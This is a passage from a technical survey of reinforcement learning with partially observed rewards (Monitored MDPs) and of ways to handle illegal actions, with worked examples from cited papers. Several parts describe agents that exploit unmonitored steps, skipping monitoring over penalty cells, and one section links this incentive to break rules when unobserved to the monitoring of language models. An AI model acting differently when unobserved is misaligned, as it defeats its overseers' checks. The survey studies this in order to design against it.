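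- The *environment reward* $r^e$ is what the task assigns to an action, whether or not the agent observes it.
- The *monitor state* $s^m$ might be whether the owner is at home or a sensor is on.
- The *monitor action* $a^m$ might be a request for feedback.
- The *monitor reward* $r^m$ is often a cost, such as −0.2 for each step with monitoring.
- The *proxy reward* $\hat r^e$ is what the agent observes in place of $r^e$. It is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable".

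The agent should maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^e_t + r^m_t\right)$$

although it observes $\hat r^e_t$ and not $r^e_t$. The monitor affects only what the agent observes, so spilled water costs just as much when the owner is out.

The learner has to treat ⊥ as some value or handle it another way, and the obvious choices fail. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent moves between three places in a row, A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10, and moving back gives +2. A round trip between B and C gives −1 and +1, so it is the better of the two trips. The agent can request monitoring at any step without penalty. If the learner counts ⊥ as 0, the agent can skip monitoring on the way to A and request it on the way back. The round trip to A then appears to total +2, when it actually totals −8.

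Parisi and colleagues compared five versions of Q-learning on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In two of the three set-ups, some cells give a reward of −10. Each step with monitoring gives −0.2, and an episode ends at the goal or after 50 steps. In the first two set-ups, the agent uses a separate action to ask to see each reward. In the third, it presses a button in one of the cells to turn monitoring on or off, and the initial setting is random in each episode. Each version learned the same policy in all 100 runs of 10,000 steps.

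| What the learner does with ⊥ | No penalties | Penalties | Penalties and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Not optimal | Not optimal | Not optimal |
| Skips the update | Not optimal | Not optimal | Not optimal |
| Keeps separate values for environment and monitor, and maximises their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Not optimal |
| Keeps separate values, and puts the environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Not optimal |
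| Fills in a prediction from rewards observed earlier | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

The learner that counted ⊥ as 0 walked over the penalty cells without monitoring and asked for monitoring when it reached the goal. The learner that skipped updates when the reward was ⊥ asked for monitoring everywhere, because it never learned the value of doing anything else. In the version where a button controlled monitoring, it acted at random whenever monitoring was off.

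The third learner got stuck in the top left corner, walking into a wall until the time limit. With monitoring on, its environment values there were highest for going down, along the safe path. Its monitor values were highest for going right, over the penalty cells, because that would end the episode and the monitoring cost sooner. The sum of the two was highest for up and left, which both lead into a wall. The fourth learner reached the goal safely but left monitoring on, because pressing the button was a detour according to its environment values.

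The fifth learner keeps a table of the average observed reward for each environment state and action, and uses that average when the reward is missing. The averages don't depend on the monitor, so once the learner has observed a penalty of 10 in a cell, it also counts the penalty on unmonitored visits. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to keep returning to every combination of environment and monitor states, every environment reward must be observable in some circumstances, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the real reward or ⊥.

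If a monitor clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, for example, the round trip between A and B would appear to earn 0, the same as the one between B and C. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* deals with false reward signals like this. For instance, a faulty sensor might report the maximum reward in a state where the true reward is small.

Even when the conditions hold, learning takes longer. With noisy rewards, a learner that always observed the reward converged up to twice as fast as the one with the table.

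### The button that a good agent leaves alone

The convergence proof assumes that the agent explores enough to observe every reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how hard this can be. In its example, an agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the other. A button turns monitoring on, with a penalty of 1 per step. Without monitoring, the agent still earns the coins but observes ⊥. The best policy goes right without touching the button, but the agent must touch it during training to learn which coin is worth more.

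A standard way to encourage exploration is *optimism*, where the learner starts with high estimates for every action, tries whichever looks best, and lowers an estimate when the reward is lower than expected. Here the agent picks up the left coin and observes ⊥, so the estimate stays high. Both coins still look equally good, but the left one is closer and pressing the button has a known penalty. The agent therefore takes the small coin in every episode, however long it trains. This happens even if it gets informative rewards in all the other cells.

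*Directed exploration*, the remedy in the same paper, chooses where to explore without using reward estimates. At each time step $t$, the learner finds the state-action pair it has tried least often, which it has tried $N$ times. If $\log t / N$ is above a fixed threshold, it goes to that pair. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, it explores at step 1,000 if it has tried some pair fewer than 7 times, and at step 1,000,000 if fewer than 14, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. To reach these pairs, the learner learns a separate value function for each one, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. This reward is never missing because the learner can compute it itself.

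The tests covered several small environments and five kinds of monitor, with 100 runs each. Only directed exploration found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Optimism did best when the environment was deterministic and every reward was observable, but it failed even when the monitor withheld half of the non-zero rewards at random. However, directed exploration makes the agent deliberately try everything many times, including each illegal action, which is harmless in a simulated corridor but could be unacceptable for a robot in a house.

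### Paying for rewards, and rewards that arrive in batches

Before Mon-MDPs, researchers studied a simpler version of the problem called *active reinforcement learning*. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) define it in *Active Reinforcement Learning* as a setting in which the agent observes a reward only if it makes a query, which subtracts a cost $c > 0$ from its return. The agent receives the reward whether or not it queries, so a query is worthwhile only if the answer improves later decisions enough to outweigh $c$. In the ten-step game with a hidden rule, observing the first reward raises the expected return from 4 to 9.4 before subtracting the query cost, so the agent should query that reward if $c$ is below 5.4 and has no reason to query again after that.

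Few problems are this easy. Krueger and colleagues point out that computing the exact value of reward information is intractable even for multi-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average payoffs. So they propose and test rules of thumb. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, treat the agent's beliefs about the environment as part of the state, so that planning can account for the value of better information. In one of their examples, every reward affects the value of the first decision, and the agent should query everywhere.

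Active reinforcement learning assumes that a request for the reward always works, carries a fixed penalty and returns its exact value. In a Mon-MDP, a request can fail, or the agent may have to walk across the room and press a button to make one.

Rewards can also arrive late and lumped together. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025), each action $a$ has a probability $\beta(a)$ of triggering an observation of the current state and the total reward since the last observation. Between observations, the agent has only the last state it observed and its own actions since. If it takes five actions and then observes a total of −1, it can't tell from that total which action incurred the penalty, so it has to compare many such stretches to find out.

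Ryabchenko and Mou prove that the total shortfall of their algorithm over $K$ episodes still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the known rate for comparable problems with full observation. The average shortfall per episode therefore roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. But the shortfall is relative to the best policy with the same gaps in its observations, and that policy may be poor. For example, it could walk into a wall several times before the next observation arrives.

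### Rewards that the learner can never observe

Sometimes no button reveals the reward. Parisi and colleagues call two Mon-MDPs indistinguishable if, under every policy, each sequence of observations has the same probability in both. A Mon-MDP is *solvable* if some policy is optimal for every Mon-MDP indistinguishable from it. If a single cell always shows ⊥, its reward might be +1 or −1, and a policy that is right in one case may be wrong in the other. If every reward is always ⊥, the problem is *hopeless*, and the agent can learn nothing about the task except how the environment moves.

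For cases in between, the same authors suggest that the agent assume every reward it can never observe is as low as possible, and follow the policy with the highest return under that assumption. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) turned this into an algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. They illustrate the principle with an agent that can choose between a snake on the right, gold above, and something on the left that it can never observe. The agent goes for the gold, even if a more valuable treasure lies to the left.

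Pessimism alone would stop the agent from finding out which rewards are observable, so the algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode:

1. In an *optimize* episode, the agent plans with estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty, but assumes the minimum for any environment reward it has never observed.
2. In an *observe* episode, it heads for places where it might observe a reward for the first time. After $n$ failed attempts, the algorithm takes the chance of success to be at most $1 - e^{-\beta/n}$, where $\beta$ sets the confidence level. With $\beta = 3$, that is 63% after 3 failures and 1% after 300, so the agent gradually gives up.

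In the practical version, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the worst-case optimum at all but a limited number of steps:

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}\right)$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum episode length, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. If the monitor shows a reward only one time in twenty, the bound is twenty times larger. The paper shows that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable in a simpler bandit setting.

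The algorithm outperformed directed exploration on 43 of 48 benchmarks and roughly matched it on the other five. In another test, some cells gave a reward of −10 but always showed ⊥, and the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The algorithm learned to avoid the ⊥ cells, while directed exploration kept visiting them, partly because it started with random reward estimates that it could never correct for those cells. Kazemipour and colleagues note that directed exploration would also converge if it started with pessimistic estimates. The algorithm needed 30% fewer steps when it was given the monitor's rules in advance. The researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment.

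### Imperceptible rewards

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), the AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy asked what kind of reward an agent can learn about at all. The agent in this setting does not perceive its reward directly but can estimate it through an experiment, possibly a costly one. For example, someone in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa usually doesn't see the result, but could in principle go and check.

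Sometimes nothing the agent observes gives it information about the reward, so more experience does not help. In Kosoy's first example, the agent starts in a state worth ½. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent does not know which is which, and all states look the same. If each action is equally likely to be the right one and the discount factor is 0.9, every policy has an expected return of 5, while an agent that knew the right action would get 9.5.

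Kosoy rules out such cases by attaching rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state $\mu$ specifies the probability of every future observation after every possible sequence of actions. Two situations that no experiment could tell apart are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. An *instrumental reward function* $R$ is a continuous function of these states that is also affine:

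$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\nu) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

The agent can't distinguish a mixture of two instrumental states from a lottery between them, so the mixture should be worth the lottery's expected value.

Kosoy proves that an equivalent definition uses experiments. For every instrumental reward function there is a policy $\pi$ that is certain to end, and a score $r$ for the resulting history $h$ of actions and observations, such that

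$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu\pi}[r(h)]$$

The agent can run the experiment and get an estimate that is right on average. In one of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see the colour of every ball but does not know which metal is heavier. Although the robot observes the full state, it has to run an experiment to learn the reward.

The main theorem bounds the *regret*, the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows the environment from the start. Leaving out a constant factor, the regret in average reward per step is at most

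$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\mathrm{est}})(D_{\mathrm{MB}}+1)(D_{\mathrm{RVO}}+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Here $\tau$ measures how much the starting state can matter in the long run, $t_{\mathrm{est}}$ is the longest expected duration of the experiment, and the two $D$ terms measure the complexity of the possible reward functions. The regret goes to zero as the agent's horizon grows, so an agent can learn to do well by a reward it never directly perceives. But it learns more slowly, since the corresponding bound for perceived rewards has a square root. Going from a horizon of a thousand steps ($\gamma = 0.999$) to a million makes the cube-root factor about 8 times smaller, and the square-root factor about 22 times smaller.

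*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes the algorithm behind the proof. The algorithm samples a hypothesis about the environment according to its current probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then runs the reward experiment in an "interlude" before sampling again. The interludes take time away from the task, but without them the agent could pursue the wrong reward indefinitely.

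The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state and can recover from any mistake. If an experiment could destroy the agent, Kosoy suggests that the agent rely on an outside advisor that knows which actions are safe. In related work, Kosoy proves that regret still grows more slowly than time when only the advisor sees the reward.

### Guessing the missing rewards

The algorithms above need few enough states to count visits to each one. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) uses neural networks instead. The agent waters plants on a 10 × 10 grid with more than $10^{18}$ possible states. It gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. One network learns to predict rewards, using the ones the agent observes as training data, and a deep Q-network learns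 from the predictions.

When each request to see a reward carried a penalty of 0.2, the agent learned to water properly and then stopped making requests. In a second experiment, it observed rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because watering might be bad in the right half. The agent still watered plants about equally well in both halves, because the reward network had generalised from the left half to the right.

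The third experiment added cacti to the right half only. Watering a cactus reduces the reward by 1, and cacti look different from other plants in the agent's input. The agent still watered them about as often as it watered the other plants. Training did not teach it to avoid cacti because the training algorithm never received a penalty for watering one. More training on the same data would not change this.

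To make the agent more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling then trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points, expecting them to predict different rewards for unfamiliar plants. The method repeatedly samples 10 of the networks and improves the policy's average return under the 5 least favourable, or its return under the single worst. In this test, the left half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the right half also had unfamiliar kinds of plants. With a single reward network, the agent watered one unfamiliar kind an average of 4.01 times per episode, about as often as ordinary plants, though the 95% interval ran from 0.81 to 8.02. Both cautious policies watered that kind about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16 to 30% more often.

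The result is encouraging, but the agent had already observed penalties for watering cacti in the left half, so the test does not show that caution would have protected the cacti in the earlier experiment. Caution can also be a mistake, because an unfamiliar plant may need water.

Some of these results apply more fully than others to large trained agents. The impossibility results apply at any size, because if two reward functions produce identical training data, a bigger network cannot learn from that data which one is right. The danger of counting a missing penalty as zero also doesn't depend on the size of the grid, because it comes from the arithmetic of the update. Any training process that records no penalty when nobody is checking gives the agent the same incentive to break rules unobserved. This concern arises again in the monitoring of language models.

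The convergence guarantees apply much less readily to large models, because they require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly. The cactus experiment shows that a network can extend a reward to a case where it doesn't apply, but not how often a large model would do so. A language model that has read about cacti might not water them, even if it has never been penalized for watering one. That depends on what it learned elsewhere, so we can't predict it from a small network trained from scratch on a grid.

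## Game and control experiments: penalties, masks and ending the episode

A user of MathWorks software described the failure on the company's help forum in the question *How to handle invalid/illegal actions/moves in Reinforcement Learning toolbox?*, which received its only answer in August 2019. Some moves in the user's environment were illegal in some states. When the environment ignored them, the agent repeated the same move until it reached the limit. Giving a negative reward and stopping the episode did not seem to work either. Replacing the illegal move with the next possible one gave better results, but the user doubted that this was a good solution and wanted to copy the Go program AlphaGo, whose designers set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero.

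Researchers have since tested versions of all four approaches on games and simulated robots, and the results explain most of what happened to this user.

### Ignoring illegal actions

Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, explain why Q-learning struggles when an environment simply rejects illegal actions. The agent stays in the same state and gets a reward of 0, so the target for the rejected action is

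$$Q(s,a_{\text{rejected}}) = 0 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a rejected action is worth 99% as much as the best action in that state. If the best action is worth 1, the rejected action is worth 0.99, so a small estimation error can make the rejected action look better. Early in training, before the agent has earned any reward, there is no difference to learn.

Seurin and colleagues tested this in a maze with five types of room. The agent could turn left, turn right or go forward, but each type of room had its own copy of these three actions, so only 3 of the 15 actions worked in any room. The background colour showed which three, so the rule was visible to the agent. An ordinary deep Q-network reached the exit only 20% of the time. It usually learned the right actions for one type of room and took forbidden actions "over and over" in the others.

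Their remedy uses a flag that records whether the environment rejected the action. The training algorithm adds a second loss:

$$J_F = Q(s,a^-) - \min_{a\in V_s}\left[Q(s,a) - m\right]$$

Here $a^-$ is the rejected action, $V_s$ is the set of valid actions, and $m$ is a margin of 0.1. Suppose the valid actions have estimates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the rejected one has 0.99. The rejected action's estimate should be at most $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, so the loss is $0.99 - 0.4 = 0.59$, and training pushes the estimates apart. The algorithm isn't given $V_s$, so a second network learns to predict it from the actions the agent has tried.

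With this loss, the agent took fewer forbidden actions and learned to find the exit. The results were similar in a text adventure with 46 commands, such as "take sword", most of which the game rejects at any given moment. The ordinary network solved that game about half the time and otherwise never found the reward.

The loss ranks rejected actions below every valid action, even disastrous ones. This is harmless as long as some valid action is useful. But if every valid action loses points, the best option might be to waste a turn on a rejected action, which the loss teaches the agent not to do.

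This method suits cases where the agent's observations show which actions are illegal. The designer doesn't need to know the rules in advance, but the environment has to flag rejected actions during training. The agent doesn't need the flag after training. If the rules were hidden from the agent, the second network could learn only how often each action is illegal.

### Penalties and masks

A penalty makes the difference between legal and illegal actions larger than 1%. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared penalties with *action masking*, which sets the probability of illegal actions to zero before the agent chooses. The experiments used a simple real-time strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. The agent gets 1 point for harvesting a resource and 1 for bringing it back to base, and a game lasts at most 200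 steps.

At each step the agent selects a square, and the action is invalid unless the square contains one of the agent's units. The agent usually has two units, so a random choice is valid with probability 2/16 on a 4×4 map but only 2/576 on a 24×24 map. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps, four times for each setting. The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes.

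| Map | No penalty | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 | Mask | Mask in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 | 17.37 |

On the three larger maps, agents without a penalty selected an invalid unit at almost every step, about 193 times per episode on the 10×10 map and 199 on the 24×24 map. Agents with a penalty almost never did so, except those with the largest penalty on the largest map, which averaged about 50 invalid selections per episode. The penalty therefore usually stopped the illegal actions, as intended, but the agents then harvested almost nothing.

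A likely reason is that the penalties outweigh the reward. On the 24×24 map, an agent that chooses at random makes 287 invalid selections on average before its first valid one. Even at −0.01 each, these add up to nearly 3 points, while the first harvest earns 1 point and requires the right type of action and the right direction. The agent can most easily learn to select a valid unit and do nothing useful with it. Huang and Ontañón note that a penalty of −1 seemed to discourage exploration. The best penalty size was also hard to find. On the smallest map, −0.01 gave a perfect result, while −1 gave nothing.

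On the 10×10 map, agents trained with the mask earned their first reward after about 250 steps, or 0.05% of training. Agents trained without it took roughly 8,000 to 17,000 steps, or 1.6% to 3.4% of training.

Suppose the agent is next to the wall again, and its network gives "right" the highest score. The mask replaces that score with a huge negative number before it reaches the softmax.

| | Up | Down | Left | Right (wall) |
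|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability without the mask | 22% | 8% | 8% | 61% |
| Probability with the mask | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| Change in score if "up" returns 1 | +0.42 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

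The last column of the table also shows the weakness of the method. The update doesn't change the score of "right", so if the designer removed the mask, the agent would still walk into the wall with a probability of 56%. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) makes the same point about scheduling machines in a factory, where the update lowers the score of a valid action that turns out badly but not the score of an invalid one.

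When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agents went back to selecting invalid units, about 151 times in 200 steps on the 24×24 map. On the larger maps, they still harvested far more than agents trained with penalties, because the game ignored the invalid selections and the randomness of the policy soon produced a valid one.

Designers can also apply the mask when choosing actions but leave it out of the update. On the smallest map, this raised the return to 59.61, because the agent learned to harvest on the other side of the map too. But the policy changed much more sharply from one update to the next, and on the 24×24 map it took 49% of training to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for proper masking.

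A penalty can teach a visible rule, or an inferable one if the policy has the necessary memory. The designer has to detect violations and find a suitable penalty size during training, but doesn't have to do either in deployment. Masking works for visible, inferable and hidden rules, because whoever computes the mask supplies the rule. But the designer must be able to work out the legal actions before every move, in both training and deployment.

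Checking whether an action is legal can take a lot of computation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives the example of designing a building, where checking whether one change meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulations. The paper also criticises penalties as a way to learn a mask. An action's legality is fixed, so one attempt can reveal it, but a penalty mixes that information with noisy rewards, and the learner needs many attempts to separate the two.

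### Training that suppresses valid actions

Huang and Ontañón prove that masking is legitimate, but their proof doesn't explain why training without a mask goes so badly. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. For example, in a corridor that leads to a staircase, the action "descend" is invalid, and each update there lowers its score. Because the network uses many of the same weights for the corridor and the staircase, the score also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever been there.

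Suppose there are $n$ actions, all equally likely at first, and action $a$ is valid in state $s^*$ but invalid in every state the agent has visited. After $T$ updates,

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}\eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\phi(s)$ is the list of features the network uses to represent state $s$, and $A_\tau(s,a)$ is the advantage of the invalid action, which is negative. An update suppresses the action more if the network represents the staircase and the corridor with similar features, if the agent still tries the action often, and if trying it is much worse than the average choice.

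This holds because each update changes the scores at $s^*$ by amounts that sum to zero. The softmax denominator, which is the sum of the exponentials of these scores, therefore never drops below its starting value. The numerator for action $a$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{-K_T}$, so the probability shrinks at least as much.

Zabounidis and colleagues describe this as exponential decay. It is exponential in $K_T$, but not necessarily in the number of updates, because each term is multiplied by the agent's probability of trying the action and so shrinks as the action gets rarer. The theorem also assumes fixed features, while a real network keeps changing them.

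A standard countermeasure is to add a bonus for randomness to the reward. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability then can't fall below

$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the bonus and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. This guarantee is very weak. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and the values that Huang and Ontañón used, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the floor is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

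The main experiment used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. The "descend" action works only when the agent is on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability was between 50% and 100%.

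In Craftax, an invalid action has no effect and carries no penalty. Suppression therefore doesn't require a penalty, because wasting a step is enough to make the action's advantage negative. Adding a penalty makes the advantage more negative, so according to the formula it should speed up suppression.

Given enough training, the unmasked agents largely recovered. After a billion frames, the best of three network designs had a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, and the simplest had 26.9 and 30.4. In a smaller version of the game, masking made little difference, and one design did slightly worse with it. Huang and Ontañón stopped after 500,000 steps, so we can't tell from their experiment whether unmasked agents would eventually have caught up on the larger maps. The Craftax results suggest that much of the harm from training without a mask is delay, which more training can overcome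 if the agent eventually reaches the states where the action is valid.

Zabounidis and colleagues also looked for a way to deploy agents without a mask. An agent trained with a mask doesn't need to learn when "descend" is legal, and its network represented legal and illegal situations almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.8 or higher. Their remedy, *feasibility classification*, adds an output for each action that predicts whether that action is legal. The network learns these predictions from the true mask during training, and they replace the mask in deployment. Training gives more weight to prediction errors that would change the agent's behaviour more.

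| Training method, best network design | Return in Craftax with the true mask | Return with predicted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier, ordinary weighting | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and classifier, weighted by effect on behaviour | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The return of −0.9 is what an agent would get by losing nine health points with no achievements. This collapse is much worse than the one Huang and Ontañón found. The test itself may account for some of it, because an agent trained with the mask alone has no trained classifier to make predictions. The weighted classifier avoids the collapse, but its 43.2 is no better than the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask. The classifier's advantage is that people can inspect and correct the predicted mask.

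Feasibility classification works for visible rules, and for inferable ones if the network has memory, but it can't predict a hidden rule. The designer needs the true mask for every action during training, but no mask in deployment. The training masks contain more information than the rejection flags that Seurin and colleagues use. This suits robots that learn in simulation, where the program can look up which actions are legal.

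### Ending the episode

If an illegal action ends the episode, the agent can take at most one illegal action per episode, whatever its policy has learned and whether or not the agent observes the penalty.

PettingZoo, a library of multi-player games for reinforcement learning, has a wrapper that ends the game for everyone when a player makes an illegal move. That player gets a reward the designer set in advance, and the others get 0. The wrapper requires an action mask in each observation, so a designer who can use it could instead use the mask to prevent illegal moves.

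In the ten-step game with a hidden rule, suppose the first illegal action ended the episode. An agent that always plays A would earn 10 in 70% of episodes and −1 in the other 30%, for an expected return of 6.7, compared with 4 if episodes continued. The agent doesn't need to observe the penalty, because A must be legal if the game continues after the first step. But an agent that observes the penalty and continues can get 9.4. The extra 2.7 comes from the nine legal steps it can take after an illegal first action.

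*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that ending the episode also makes learning easier. Episodes are shorter and there are fewer policies to search. The agent doesn't have to learn what to do after a violation, since an ideal policy never commits one.

If every violation ends the episode, the policy never practises recovering from one. *CaT* (2024), which deals with legged robots, adds that ending the episode this way can make the agent too cautious and impair exploration. If the agent enters a region where everything counts as a violation, the episode always ends there, so the agent learns nothing about getting out.

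An agent can sometimes score higher by ending an episode early. Suppose an illegal pick-up ended the episode in the Taxi game. A poorly trained taxi that would otherwise drive around for 100 steps, losing 1 point per step, would lose only 10 points if it made an illegal pick-up at the start. Training would then reinforce the illegal action.

*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) avoided this problem in a simulated shop. A robot, Robby, had to pick up a pack of batteries, pay at the till and leave by the door, in that order. It got a reward for each norm it fulfilled and lost 0.0001 points per step. After a violation, one version continued the episode without further rewards. The other restarted at once and also deducted the penalties for the steps Robby would otherwise have taken. Step penalties total 0.2 points over a full episode of 2,000 steps.

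The two versions performed similarly over ten trials, though restarting did slightly better. Tomic and colleagues had expected restarts to help, because they save time and avoid updating the agent on steps that can no longer earn a reward. Robby's input included which actions it had already carried out, so it could observe what the rule about their order depended on.

How much must an agent lose if it has to discover the rules through episodes that end? Reboul and colleagues study a model in which each attempt reveals exactly how far the action is from being legal. A list of $d$ features determines whether an action is legal, and an episode can earn up to $H$. In the worst case, any algorithm loses at least

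$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\,d-1\}$$

over $T$ episodes. With $H = 100$ and $d = 21$, that is 500 points in the long run, or five perfect episodes. A learning algorithm that never repeats a known violation, and otherwise assumes the best about untested actions, loses at most 2,100. The loss stops growing because the rules are the same in every episode and the algorithm remembers them.

Choosing more carefully where to experiment often reduces the loss. Reboul and colleagues describe an agent that faces a row of doors. One leads to a perfect score, some lead to a chain of states worth almost as much, and the rest end the episode. The same choice of doors comes up again at the end of the chain. An agent that assumes the best about untested doors keeps trying them at the start, where a mistake forfeits the whole episode. Once the agent has found the chain, it does better to take it and test a new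 door at the end, where only one point is at stake.

Robot designers often use a milder version, in which a violation ends the episode only when calculating rewards. In *CaT*, the simulation continues, but each violation creates a probability, proportional to its size, that future rewards stop counting. If the maximum probability is 20% and a violation is half as large as the largest recent ones, the agent loses 10% of its expected future reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead multiplies future rewards by $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $c$ is the total size of the violations at that step. With $\lambda = 1$, ten violations of size 0.1 in a row reduce later rewards to 37% of their original value.

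These methods give the agent a reason to reduce a violation that is already under way, but they don't limit it to one violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) also uses *CaT*'s scheme, and points out that the optimal policy will generally accept some violations when they gain more reward than they are expected to lose. The designer has to measure the size of each violation in training and decide how much reward the agent should lose for it.

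Sometimes a person ends the episode, for reasons that nobody has written down. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a passenger who gets more and more annoyed with a self-driving car. Each action has a cost $c_t$ that the agent can't observe, and the probability that the passenger stops the car at step $h$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(b - \sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t\right)}$$

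With $b = 6$ and a cost of 1 per mistake, the passenger has a 0.2% chance of stopping the car at each step before any mistakes, 5% after three and 50% after six. So the agent can repeat a mistake several times before the episode ends.

The agent learns the costs from when the passenger does and doesn't stop the car. The policy then receives the estimated total cost so far as an extra input. This input acts as an estimated violation signal, although nobody reports violations.

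Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game in which the agent earns points by overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. In another, they based the passenger on 512 occasions when human supervisors had stopped the car.

| Agent | Reward, coins | Reward, modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Recurrent policy | 3.4 | 5.0 |
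| Penalty when the passenger stops the car | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Estimated costs as an input | 8.7 | 8.3 |

The recurrent policy had enough information to work out the costs, but with the coins it did worse than the ordinary policy without memory. Learning the costs separately made training 67% slower on average.

The coins were visible and the passenger's dislike of them was constant, so this was a visible rule with a penalty that the training algorithm had to infer. The agent could infer the running total from the history. The designer doesn't need to know the penalties in advance but must assume that they add up in roughly this way. If each passenger disliked different things and gave no sign of it until stopping the car, the rule would be hidden, and the method could learn only what passengers dislike on average.

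Ending the episode on the first illegal action works for visible, inferable and hidden rules, if someone can detect the violation as soon as it happens. But in deployment, it means abandoning the task, and an agent restarted with the same weights in the same situation may well repeat the mistake in the next episode.

A designer can combine a mask with ending the episode. In *VAM* (2026), a study of language models that play chess, the model's input includes a list of permitted moves, and any other move gets a fixed penalty and ends the episode. The list makes even an arbitrary restriction visible to the model, but the designer has to know the permitted moves in advance. As the penalty grows towards infinity, the optimal policy gives zero probability to moves outside the list, as with an ordinary mask, but a policy still in training might give them some probability.

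### Overriding the action

The forum user's most successful attempt was to replace an illegal move with the next possible one. What the agent learns depends on which of the two moves the program records.

Suppose a supervisor replaces every attempt to walk into the wall with standing still. If the program records the attempted action, "right", then Q-learning lowers the estimate for "right" to that of a wasted step, which is the weak signal that Seurin and colleagues describe. If the program records "stand still", the estimate for "right" never changes, so an agent that starts with an estimate for "right" that is too high will keep attempting it.

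*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) reports a related problem in controlling a power grid. When the agent tries to disconnect a line that is already disconnected, a program can replace that action with doing nothing. But the agent then wastes much of its exploration on invalid attempts, and these replacements get confused with deliberate decisions to do nothing. The researchers chose masking instead.

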